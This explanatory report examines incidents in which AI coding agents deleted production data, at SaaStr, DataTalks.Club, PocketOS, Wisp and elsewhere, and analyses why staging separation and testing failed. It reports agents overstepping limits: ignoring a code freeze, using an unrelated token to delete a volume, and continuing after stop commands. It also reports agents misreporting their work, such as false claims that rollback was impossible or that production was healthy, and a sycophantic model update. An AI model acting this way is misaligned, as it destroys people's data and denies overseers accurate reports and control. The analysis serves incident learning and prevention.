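Replit runs a platform where people describe the application they want and an AI agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was using it to build an application for the SaaStr community. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the application's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

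At the time, Replit gave each application a single database for both development and live use. The agent was therefore connected to the real records whenever it tried something out, and could reach them without a stolen password or a wrong setting. The SaaStr team had not realised that the version they were experimenting with shared its data with the live one.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and the agent then ran destructive commands on the live data.

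Fortune reported that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked at the empty results, run commands without authorisation and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text, and this agent's other answers were unreliable. For example, it wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although SaaStr had been building the application for nine days.

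The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier saved state because it had destroyed every version. This answer could have made the loss permanent, but Lemkin recovered the data. SaaStr presents the recovery as proof that the agent was wrong about rollback, while Fortune says only that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the error. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such an answer.

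Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and wrote that this should never be possible. Replit has since separated its development and production databases. The details of the freeze and the conversation come from Lemkin, but Masad's response does not contradict them.

With a separate development database, the freeze would still have failed, but the same commands would have destroyed only test records.

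### DataTalks.Club: a state file on the old laptop

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, kept its course platform on AWS, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he lost all of this data while setting up a different website. He described the accident soon afterwards in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, writing as alexeyondata, and again in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Both accounts are his own, but they reflect poorly on him because he teaches the tool involved.

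That tool was Terraform, which practises infrastructure as code: an engineer describes the desired servers and databases in files, and Terraform creates them. To know which of them already exist, Terraform keeps a state file, which is its list of the real resources it manages. The "plan" command compares the description with this list and shows what needs to change. "Apply" makes those changes, and "destroy" deletes everything on the list. The effect of each command therefore depends on which state file is in the folder:

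| State file in the folder | Effect of "apply" | Effect of "destroy" |
|---|---|---|
| None, as on a new laptop | Creates everything again | Deletes nothing |
| A new one that lists only duplicates | Creates whatever is still missing from the list | Deletes the duplicates |
| The original one | Changes only what differs from the description | Deletes the live platform |

Grigorev went through all three rows in about an hour.

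He wanted to move the website of AI Shipping Labs, a new community he was starting, to AWS. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to create a separate Terraform project for it. He instead added the site to the existing project so both sites could share a private network, which he thought might save $5 to $10 a month. As a result, a command meant for the new site could also affect the course platform.

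At about 10 pm the agent ran Terraform's "plan" command and then "apply". Grigorev expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources. He was running the agent in a mode that skips requests for permission, so it was already creating resources while he wondered about the number. He stopped it, but by then the account contained some duplicates.

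He then asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. He told Rootly that he had explicitly ruled out touching production and had asked to see the list first. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the original state file, and copied it to his new one. Thinking the cleanup was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that the original state file had replaced the new one.

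The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates individually and proposed using "destroy" instead. It argued that Terraform had created these resources, so Terraform could remove them more cleanly. That would have been correct with the earlier state file, but with the original one, the command deleted the course database, the private network, the servers and their load balancers. Grigorev found out when the course website stopped loading.

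#### Why approval did not help

Grigorev knew about the command before it ran. In his first account he says he didn't stop it because it sounded logical, and in the interview he says he actively agreed to it. Human approval did very well in the offline tests by Wang and colleagues, but it failed here because Grigorev didn't know that the list behind the command had changed.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation. If he had read the list, he would probably have seen the course database on it. An approval step works better when the person has to look at the specific items to be deleted, not just the name of the command.

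The instruction not to touch production had a similar weakness. The agent had a plausible reason to think "destroy" was part of the permitted cleanup, so the instruction would have helped only if the agent had also checked what the state file now contained. Separate permissions would have blocked the deletion even without that check.

#### The backups went too

Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 am. But the backups had disappeared too. A log showed that AWS had made one that morning, but he couldn't open it. AWS support confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots (saved copies of its contents). Grigorev hadn't known that deleting this kind of database also deletes its automatic backups.

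Around midnight he upgraded to a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got a reply within about 40 minutes. AWS had a snapshot that he could not see in his account. After a long call and a referral to an internal team, AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev says AWS restored everything. If the snapshot was the 2 am one, it would have missed anything students submitted later that Thursday, but he mentions no such loss. While waiting, he had rebuilt much of the other infrastructure fairly quickly with Terraform. His files described the servers and networks well enough to recreate them, but didn't contain the students' homework.

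#### Who was to blame?

Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had not fully tested. He doesn't think Claude was at fault, but says he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run "destroy" if he had been working by hand. So the agent contributed by combining those two steps. He concludes that the agent should not have been able to reach production.

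He already had a development database, where he tested new code before releasing it to the live platform by hand. This protected the platform from faulty code, but one Terraform state file covered both the development and live databases, so one mistaken infrastructure command could delete both.

Afterwards, he moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection and set up nightly backups outside Terraform's control. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and put the new community's site in its own project. However, he kept everything in one AWS account, because he works alone and considers a second account too much trouble. An agent using his credentials could therefore still reach the live platform, and he acknowledges that someone can switch off the deletion protection from the command line.

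### Amazon's Kiro: an agent's decision or a wrong permission?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, stopped working in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times, relying on unnamed employees, reported in February 2026 that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and GeekWire summarised the employees' account alongside Amazon's replies.

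| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: somebody had misconfigured the access controls |
| Role of AI | AI tools were at the centre of the disruption | A coincidence: any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |
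| Human control | Engineers let the agent resolve the issue without intervention | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had broader permissions than expected |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | An AWS system, with the effect mainly in China | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries and no effect on computing, storage or databases |
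| Other incidents | At least one more in recent months | Not in AWS; the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon |

Four people familiar with the outage described it to the Financial Times, and several employees mentioned the second incident. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

The two accounts could both be true. Amazon objects to calling Kiro's actions the cause of the outage, but does not deny that Kiro was involved or that it deleted and recreated the environment. The agent may have chosen a drastic repair, and the employee's permissions may have allowed it to carry out that repair on a live service. If so, narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, whether the agent's choice or the permissions deserve more blame.

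Amazon's explanation is incomplete. Overly broad permissions explain why its systems accepted the command, but not why the request for authorisation, which is a separate safeguard, failed to stop it. Either somebody approved the deletion, or Kiro did not ask. The newspaper's sources suggest that nobody intervened, which is consistent with both possibilities.

The claim that the same thing could have happened with any tool is fair as far as permissions go, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But Amazon has not explained whether a person would have been likely to choose that repair, and how much the agent added to the risk depends on that. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells Kiro and has set targets for its own staff to use it. Readers cannot check who the employees are or how directly they saw the events, which weakens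 their account.

Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs and a frequent critic of the company, gives a more technical version in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). He says Kiro used CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, to tear down and replace a production environment. That would make the accident fairly similar to Grigorev's, but Quinn gives no source for this detail. He also objects to the phrase "one of 39 regions", saying Cost Explorer failed across AWS's entire separate mainland China system.

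No public account explains what the original task was, what the deleted environment contained, how engineers restored it, or why restoring it took 13 hours, if it did. The date is also uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December only as an approximation.

Amazon said it responded by adding several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. A second person could catch an unsafe request, but Grigorev's case shows that reviewers need to see exactly what will change.

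In March 2026, Amazon published another rebuttal, about outages of its shopping website. Quinn reports that Amazon said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from outdated internal documents. Testing the change in staging might have prevented that incident, but restricting an agent's access would not have, because a person made the change.

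### A television season and 48,000 files

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a complete season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about five weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to a server, and that the finished edit could not be restored. Many hundreds of days of work were lost.

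The server belonged to a production company. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, says it held the finished edit. It was not a production environment in the software sense, because no viewers or customers were using it as a live service. A deletion there could still do serious damage, because the server held the only usable copy of the finished season.

TV4, the channel due to show the season, disputes the agent's role. It first confirmed a technical breakdown and said it had not heard about any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently, and blamed the loss on human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that these remarks did not quite rule out AI involvement, since a person might have made the error while using an AI tool.

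TV4 later investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The investigation wasn't independent, but it is still better evidence than anonymous claims with no published records, so the deletion probably shouldn't count as an agent accident. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. Editors still had the raw footage and could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

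The evidence for the other report is even weaker. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The developer has since deleted the post. The speed, about 470 files a second, is plausible because one command can delete a whole folder. But a single deleted post is not enough to establish that the incident happened or what caused it.

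The phrase "live project" is also ambiguous. It could mean files that a running service depended on, or the folder the developer was working in. In the second case, version control might have restored most of the code, but not recent changes the developer had not yet submitted.

### No separate place to work, and a copy out of reach

SaaStr and DataTalks.Club had their agents work directly on live data, so the agents could reach it without escaping from a test environment. SaaStr had little choice, since Replit's platform supplied only one database. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev could have chosen the safer option, which the agent had recommended. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro was also working directly on a live service, but it isn't known whether Amazon's engineers had a test copy available.

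Each case would have required a different kind of separation. SaaStr needed a second database. Grigorev already had a second database, but needed a separate Terraform project and credentials that could not delete the live platform. Even in Amazon's version of events, Kiro lacked a role with narrower permissions.

In the two well-documented cases, the data was recovered because the agent had not deleted every copy. At DataTalks.Club, the agent clearly could not have deleted the remaining copy, because AWS held it outside the part of the account that Grigorev could see, and his credentials could not open it. It is less clear whether the agent at SaaStr could have deleted the saved versions, though it wrongly told Lemkin that it had.

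Neither owner had planned to recover data this way. Lemkin had to discover that the agent's answer about rollback was false, and Grigorev did not know that AWS kept a hidden snapshot. GitLab was also lucky to have an extra staging copy in 2017. Other victims may have been less lucky and less willing to publish details, so these recoveries are a poor guide to what usually happens.

A more reliable arrangement is a backup that neither the agent nor its operator's everyday credentials can delete. Grigorev's new nightly copies are separate from the database and from Terraform, so another "destroy" command would leave them intact. But they are still in the same AWS account, so an agent with enough permissions there could delete them another way.

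## How did agents reach live data from a test environment?

In April 2026, the software company PocketOS's AI agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the live database. A staging environment protects production only if nothing in it gives access to the live system, but a file on the same computer held a credential that did. In several other cases, a tool received the live database's address, and a command meant for disposable data wiped real records.

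### PocketOS: from a staging task to the live database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted while the data was still missing. PocketOS kept its database on a volume, or virtual disk, hosted by the cloud provider Railway. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

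The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed Railway's permission to do this, so it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway one request, which identified the volume only by a long string of characters. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation.

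The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume deletes them. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from firms that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment service was still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

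More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, getting involved, according to both men's statements in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane suggested in his first post, though his customers still lost a working Saturday.

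The PocketOS deletion happened on 24 April. Crane, writing on Saturday 25 April, places it on Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) also gives 24 April. Leib implies 25 April, which is the date of Crane's post, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives 27 April, when news reports appeared.

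#### Where the founder and the provider disagree

Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, matches Crane's on the sequence of events but differs on the token and the backups.

Crane says every Railway token has full powers, whatever its owner created it for. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, and that this token had the widest access possible. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Crane therefore overstated the problem, but a narrower token might not have saved the database. Managing the live site's domains presumably requires access to production, and the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict which projects and environments a token can reach, not what it can do in them. A token limited to production could probably still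 have deleted the production volume.

Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The post implies, but doesn't state, that engineers used these off-site copies to restore PocketOS.

Other customers can't count on the same recovery. In May 2026 a children's education business asked for it after a command deleted all the tables in its live database, according to docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The accepted answer on Railway's forum was that the safeguards cover deleted volumes. This customer's volume still existed, but the tables in it were gone. The customer replied that Railway's post about PocketOS had arguably led people to think they had more protection than they did.

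Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains why the volume the agent targeted held live data. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Its reply therefore doesn't establish whether the agent picked the wrong volume or the two environments used the same one. If they did share it, PocketOS's staging environment was never properly separate, and deleting "staging" storage would have destroyed live data whichever token the agent used.

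### When the settings point to the live database

PocketOS's agent had to look for a credential, but agents often don't need to because the project's settings already point to the live database.

Many projects keep the database's address and password in a file called .env, on a line named DATABASE_URL. On Replit, for example, development and production both use that name, with different values. A command therefore looks the same whether it will alter test records or real ones. If the development file holds the live address, every database command run in that folder acts on production.

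Madden summarises a user's report to the makers of Claude Code (issue 36183 on their public issue tracker) that an agent deleted 87 tables after being asked to change a single field. The .env file pointed to production, and the database tool did not check for this.

Madden also blames override flags, which make a command go ahead despite a warning. One tool's error message includes instructions to add "--accept-data-loss" to ignore its warnings about losing data. Prisma's *Prototyping your schema* describes this option as part of "db push", a command for quick experiments that changes a database to match the design in the code without a preview. If the change is likely to lose data, the developer can accept the loss or stop. That choice is reasonable when the data is a few dozen invented orders, but an agent trying to finish a task may treat the same message as instructions for finishing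 it.

Madden states that the address was wrong. The override flag's role is more of an inference, because Madden quotes two such error messages just before mentioning the 87 tables but doesn't name the command that deleted them. The wrong address matters more, because with a development address in the file, the agent could have ignored every warning and deleted only test data.

### A comparison that empties a database

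Some commands destroy data without looking dangerous. The best-documented example involves Prisma, a tool that writes database migrations based on a developer's description of the database in code.

Prisma works out the structure that a project's migrations produce by running every migration in the project's folder, in order, on a second, temporary database called a shadow database. It then compares that structure with the database or design that the developer has chosen. The shadow database has to start empty because old contents would make the result wrong.

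Normally Prisma creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. Some cloud hosts don't allow this, so the developer has to create one by hand and give Prisma its address. Prisma resets whatever database it finds at that address at the start of each run. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns developers not to enter their main database's address there, since that might delete all their data. Prisma 8, the latest version, no longer uses a shadow database.

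The "migrate diff" command lists the differences between two database structures and may need a shadow database to do so. It wipes any shadow database it uses, even though it sounds read-only and only reads the structures it compares.

#### The Supabase case of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a developer lost the contents of a live database hosted on Supabase, a cloud database service, about ten minutes after starting to use Claude Code. The most detailed report is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Its title comes from the agent's message to the developer.

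The developer was reworking a website that compares software tools. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, had a direct connection to the live database and permission to run commands and repair problems on its own. It ran Prisma's "migrate diff" command with the live database's address in place of the shadow database's, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. These held nearly 130 tool entries, along with users, reviews and likes. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

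Madden only hints at the cause, noting that Supabase is the kind of host where developers set up the shadow database by hand. Antipov and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) both name the command, but rely on what the developer wrote on Reddit. The damage fits that explanation. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, vanished completely, and the project's outdated migrations folder had no instructions for creating them, so replaying those migrations in an emptied database would leave both tables missing.

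The developer had connected this agent to production on purpose, so it didn't escape from a test environment. Its mistake was specifying production as the disposable copy in Prisma.

#### The same accident, with better evidence

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published earlier that month, gives much stronger evidence of the same mistake. Wisp, which makes blogging software, noticed a problem when returning users received new accounts. Its agent had been working in a temporary copy of the project and had not searched for credentials, but somebody had left a .env file there with full credentials for the live database after an earlier debugging session.

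Wisp's engineers examined the database. Its internal records showed that the tables were newly created, not emptied, and the list of past migrations was missing. Tables that Prisma didn't manage had survived, which also suggested that a Prisma command was responsible. The engineers searched nearly 2,000 saved agent sessions and found one in which the agent had run "migrate diff" with the live address as both the database to inspect and the shadow database. The command ran at 14:32:39, and the first new user account appeared 72 seconds later.

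Just before the command, the agent wrote that it would do "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy, so asking it what had happened would have been misleading. An approval step might not have helped, since a person could easily have approved a read-only check. The account is Wisp's own, but the session log and the database are consistent, so the cause is better established than in the Supabase case.

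People make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the command personally and losing every table in a live business database. Railway replied that it could not restore data lost through a user's own action. Two other Railway customers report passing a live address as the shadow database, one in bushmasterhtps, *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, and the other in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, where all 37 tables still existed afterwards but were empty.

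Prisma had already added a safeguard for agents. Since version 6.15, its "migrate reset" command has required explicit confirmation when it detects that an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor is running it, according to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*. But Wisp's agent ran a different command with the same effect.

### Four weaknesses in the boundary

These accidents had different causes, and a fix for one would often have left the others possible.

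| Weakness | Where it appeared | Likely effect of fixing only this |
|---|---|---|
| A live credential within the agent's reach | PocketOS's domain token; Wisp's leftover settings file | The agent could not have changed live data |
| A live address where a tool expects a test database | The 87 tables; the Supabase case; Wisp | The command would have emptied a disposable database |
| Backups that disappear along with the data | PocketOS | The deletion would still have happened, but Crane could have restored recent data without waiting for Railway |
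| An interface that treats test and live data alike | Railway's deletion request; Prisma's shadow database | A check or a waiting period could have stopped or reversed the mistake |

A perfect .env file would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent never used the database's address and instead went through the provider's controls, which sit outside the database. At Wisp, the leftover database password would still have worked even if the agent had been given the narrowest possible Railway-style token. To find out whether its staging environment is really separate, a team therefore has to check everything the agent can read on the machine, including files unrelated to the task.

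The fourth weakness, an interface that treats production and staging the same, turns a small slip into a large loss. Abdelwahab observes that a person still knows the two words mean different things. An agent may not know this, and Wisp's agent knew it but misunderstood the command. A tool can check the environment instead of relying on its user, as the Rails framework does with a label stored in the database itself. Prisma could have refused to reset any database labeled as production.

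### Who was to blame at PocketOS?

Anthropic (which made the model), Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself all had a part in the PocketOS accident. Crane's post is mostly about Cursor and Railway.

The model can be blamed because nobody had asked for a deletion and it used a credential for a purpose its owner never intended. Crane adds that PocketOS was paying for the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules. In its reply to Crane, the agent wrote that it had violated "every principle" it had been given. But the one system rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a version control program, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume breaks the spirit of that rule but not its wording. The best defence of the model is that its makers don't present it as a security barrier, and customers shouldn't use it as one.

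Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop actions that could "alter or destroy production environments", and a customer could reasonably rely on that. The best defence of Cursor comes from an unofficial reply on its forum, in *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, which attributes the problem to how these models work, not to Cursor. That may explain the bad decision, but Cursor's program carries out the model's commands, so it has a chance to stop them. It is harder to say whether Cursor should have recognised this command as destructive, because the agent used a general-purpose program for sending web requests and the word "volumeDelete" appeared only in the text it sent. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

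Railway's defence is that it received a valid request with a valid token and carried it out. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the system. Customers' automatic scripts depend on Railway carrying out valid requests, and a confirmation box would break them. This is a good argument against requiring confirmation for every request, but not against making deletions reversible. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, and within days of the accident the company extended this to requests sent by programs, which it could have done earlier without breaking anyone's scripts. Cooper's first response to Crane, that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", also suggests that Railway didn't intend deletions to be immediate.

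genxjamerican (2026), in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, makes the case against the customer. The post praises much of Crane's analysis but says the missing piece is Crane himself. Narrower tokens were available, even if they were less precise than those of some other services. PocketOS also left a powerful token where its agent could read it, and kept no recent backup outside Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* goes further and says the company was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. Both descriptions are fair, because the work was in staging but the agent's access was not confined to it.

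Crane's best answer is that PocketOS didn't know what the token could do. Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it, and Crane says they would never have stored it if they had known. This is persuasive about the token, particularly since Abdelwahab partly agrees, but much less so about the backups, because Railway had documented that wiping a volume would delete them.

Railway probably deserves the most blame for the deletion being immediate and permanent, since it had already solved that problem on its own website and its customers could not fix it themselves. PocketOS deserves more of the blame for the lost weekend, because a recent backup with another provider would have let Crane reopen on Saturday morning, whatever the model, Cursor or Railway had done on Friday.

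## What can a test environment fail to show about an AI system?

Even a test environment that is properly separate from production cannot reveal a fault that depends on something the environment lacks, such as years of real data, many users working at once or a connection to an outside service. OpenAI, Anthropic and a researcher at Meta have each described an AI system that did well in tests and then failed in real use. Some engineers therefore want teams to do more of their testing on the live system. This is a good way to find faults that harm only the users who run into them, but not to find out whether an agent will delete a shared database.

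### How copies differ from live systems

A staging environment can run the same software as production but hold different data. Flagsmith, which sells software for switching features on and off, had its first outage in 2021. According to Flagsmith's *Why You Should Be Testing in Production and The Best Practices*, the new code passed every check in a staging environment with identical software, then caused a 44-minute outage because the live data was different.

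A test can also miss problems that occur only at certain times. In May 2019 Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring live software, upgraded the operating system on all its servers after trying the upgrade in staging. In production, jobs scheduled for the start of each hour caused problems by running while new servers were still copying their data. Cofounder Charity Majors explains in Increment's *I test in prod* (2019) that the team had tested this start-up process during only 50 of the 60 minutes in the hour.

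Production load is hard to reproduce in a test environment. Some faults appear only when many things happen at once, such as two processes each waiting for the other to release a record. A team can generate artificial traffic, but Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that this traffic may not match shifts in real traffic and works poorly in systems whose stored data keeps changing. Agent developers also write few load tests. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as performance, security and resilience.

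Isolation itself causes some of the differences between a test environment and production. A staging copy of an online shop shouldn't charge real cards, so the team blocks its connection to the payment provider or replaces the provider with an imitation. Blocking the connection leaves the payment code untested. An imitation is better, but it may accept a request that the real provider would reject.

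A test environment also drifts from production when people update one and not the other. A column published by MongoDB, a database company, recommends rebuilding both environments regularly, but calls removing every difference "not a solvable problem". User behavior changes too. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that no recording of past traffic fully matches live traffic, and that new tools and new kinds of use can make earlier test results out of date.

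### Database faults that a local copy could not reproduce

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) followed Claude Code as it diagnosed eight database faults in a large technology company's system for sending marketing messages by WhatsApp, text and email. The faults occurred within ten days, and the study covers 27 agent sessions with about 3,000 tool calls, mostly commands. Pinto, who worked at the company, directed the agent and then compared the session transcripts with the code history and release record.

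In development, the agent could read all the code and run the program with a local database. In production, it could search some of the logs and write read-only database queries, which a person then had to run. Five of the eight faults depended on several processes running at the same time, and in all five the agent first settled on a wrong cause or wrote a fix that didn't hold. It fixed two of the other three on the first attempt, and at first relieved only the symptom of the third.

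One of the five shows why a local copy was not enough. A process read a batch of records to update later, but another process deleted some of them before it could. The first process then found nothing to update, and the whole run stopped before sending any messages. A single process on a laptop will never fail this way, because nothing else is deleting its records. The company also had a sandbox, but it ran an older version of the software than production and did not have the live system's load. The agent once investigated the sandbox by mistake instead of production.

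Pinto concludes that lack of access limited the agent more than weak reasoning did. The counts only partly support this, because the agent lacked some production evidence in all five cases but also made a reasoning error in four. In one, the agent tried six other explanations first, even though the setting that was slowing the system down was in a file it could read. Pinto's better argument is that production evidence, rather than further thought, corrected the errors, although in one case the agent noticed its mistake from the code.

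The study has no comparison group, and Pinto alone classified the errors. About 79% of the model calls went to a DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus, so a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes. An AI agent also wrote the system's original version, which may have given it unusually many such faults. The study is fairly good evidence that a development copy could not reproduce these failures, but weaker evidence about what a better model could have worked out.

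In response to this finding, Pinto recommends a permanent log of which process is blocking which, a way to replay live traffic in a separate environment, and narrow, recorded, read-only access for agents rather than full access to production. With that read-only access, an agent could have seen the evidence it needed without being able to delete anything.

### AI systems that passed their tests

#### GPT-4o: users liked the faulty version

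On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

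The suspected cause of the model's eagerness to please also helps explain why OpenAI's trial of the update on live users was misleading. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its user trials rely partly on the same ratings, so a model that tries too hard to please people will do well on them. OpenAI gave the trial more weight than its testers' doubts, which made its decision worse.

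#### Anthropic: faults in the machinery around the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. This depended on factors such as how many requests a chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

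Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary releases. Its evaluations missed a decline in the quality of Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read when users complained.

A test environment would have been particularly unlikely to reveal the routing fault. The model and each group of servers could pass their tests, because the mistake was in which servers received which requests. TSB had a similar problem in 2018, when requests went to the wrong data centre. Anthropic decided to also run its quality tests continuously on the production system.

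Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that the company introduced on 26 March 2026, when it changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the agent's older reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn too, so the agent kept losing the record of why it was doing things.

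The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions left idle for an hour, which a quick test is unlikely to include. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It plans to have more employees use exactly the version that customers have, and to release changes more gradually when they might reduce quality.

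#### Summer Yue: from a small inbox to a large one

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. When she gave it her real inbox in February 2026, it began deleting messages without asking.

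According to Yue's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its earlier conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction in the process. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage vary. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails. Wang and colleagues, probably describing the same accident, report more than 200. One command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on a list to keep, so the agent probably didn't delete the entire inbox.

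The explanation of the cause also comes from Yue herself, who was not certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her writing that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. If her main explanation is right, a copy of the full inbox would probably have revealed the problem harmlessly, so the case supports making tests more realistic rather than running them on live data.

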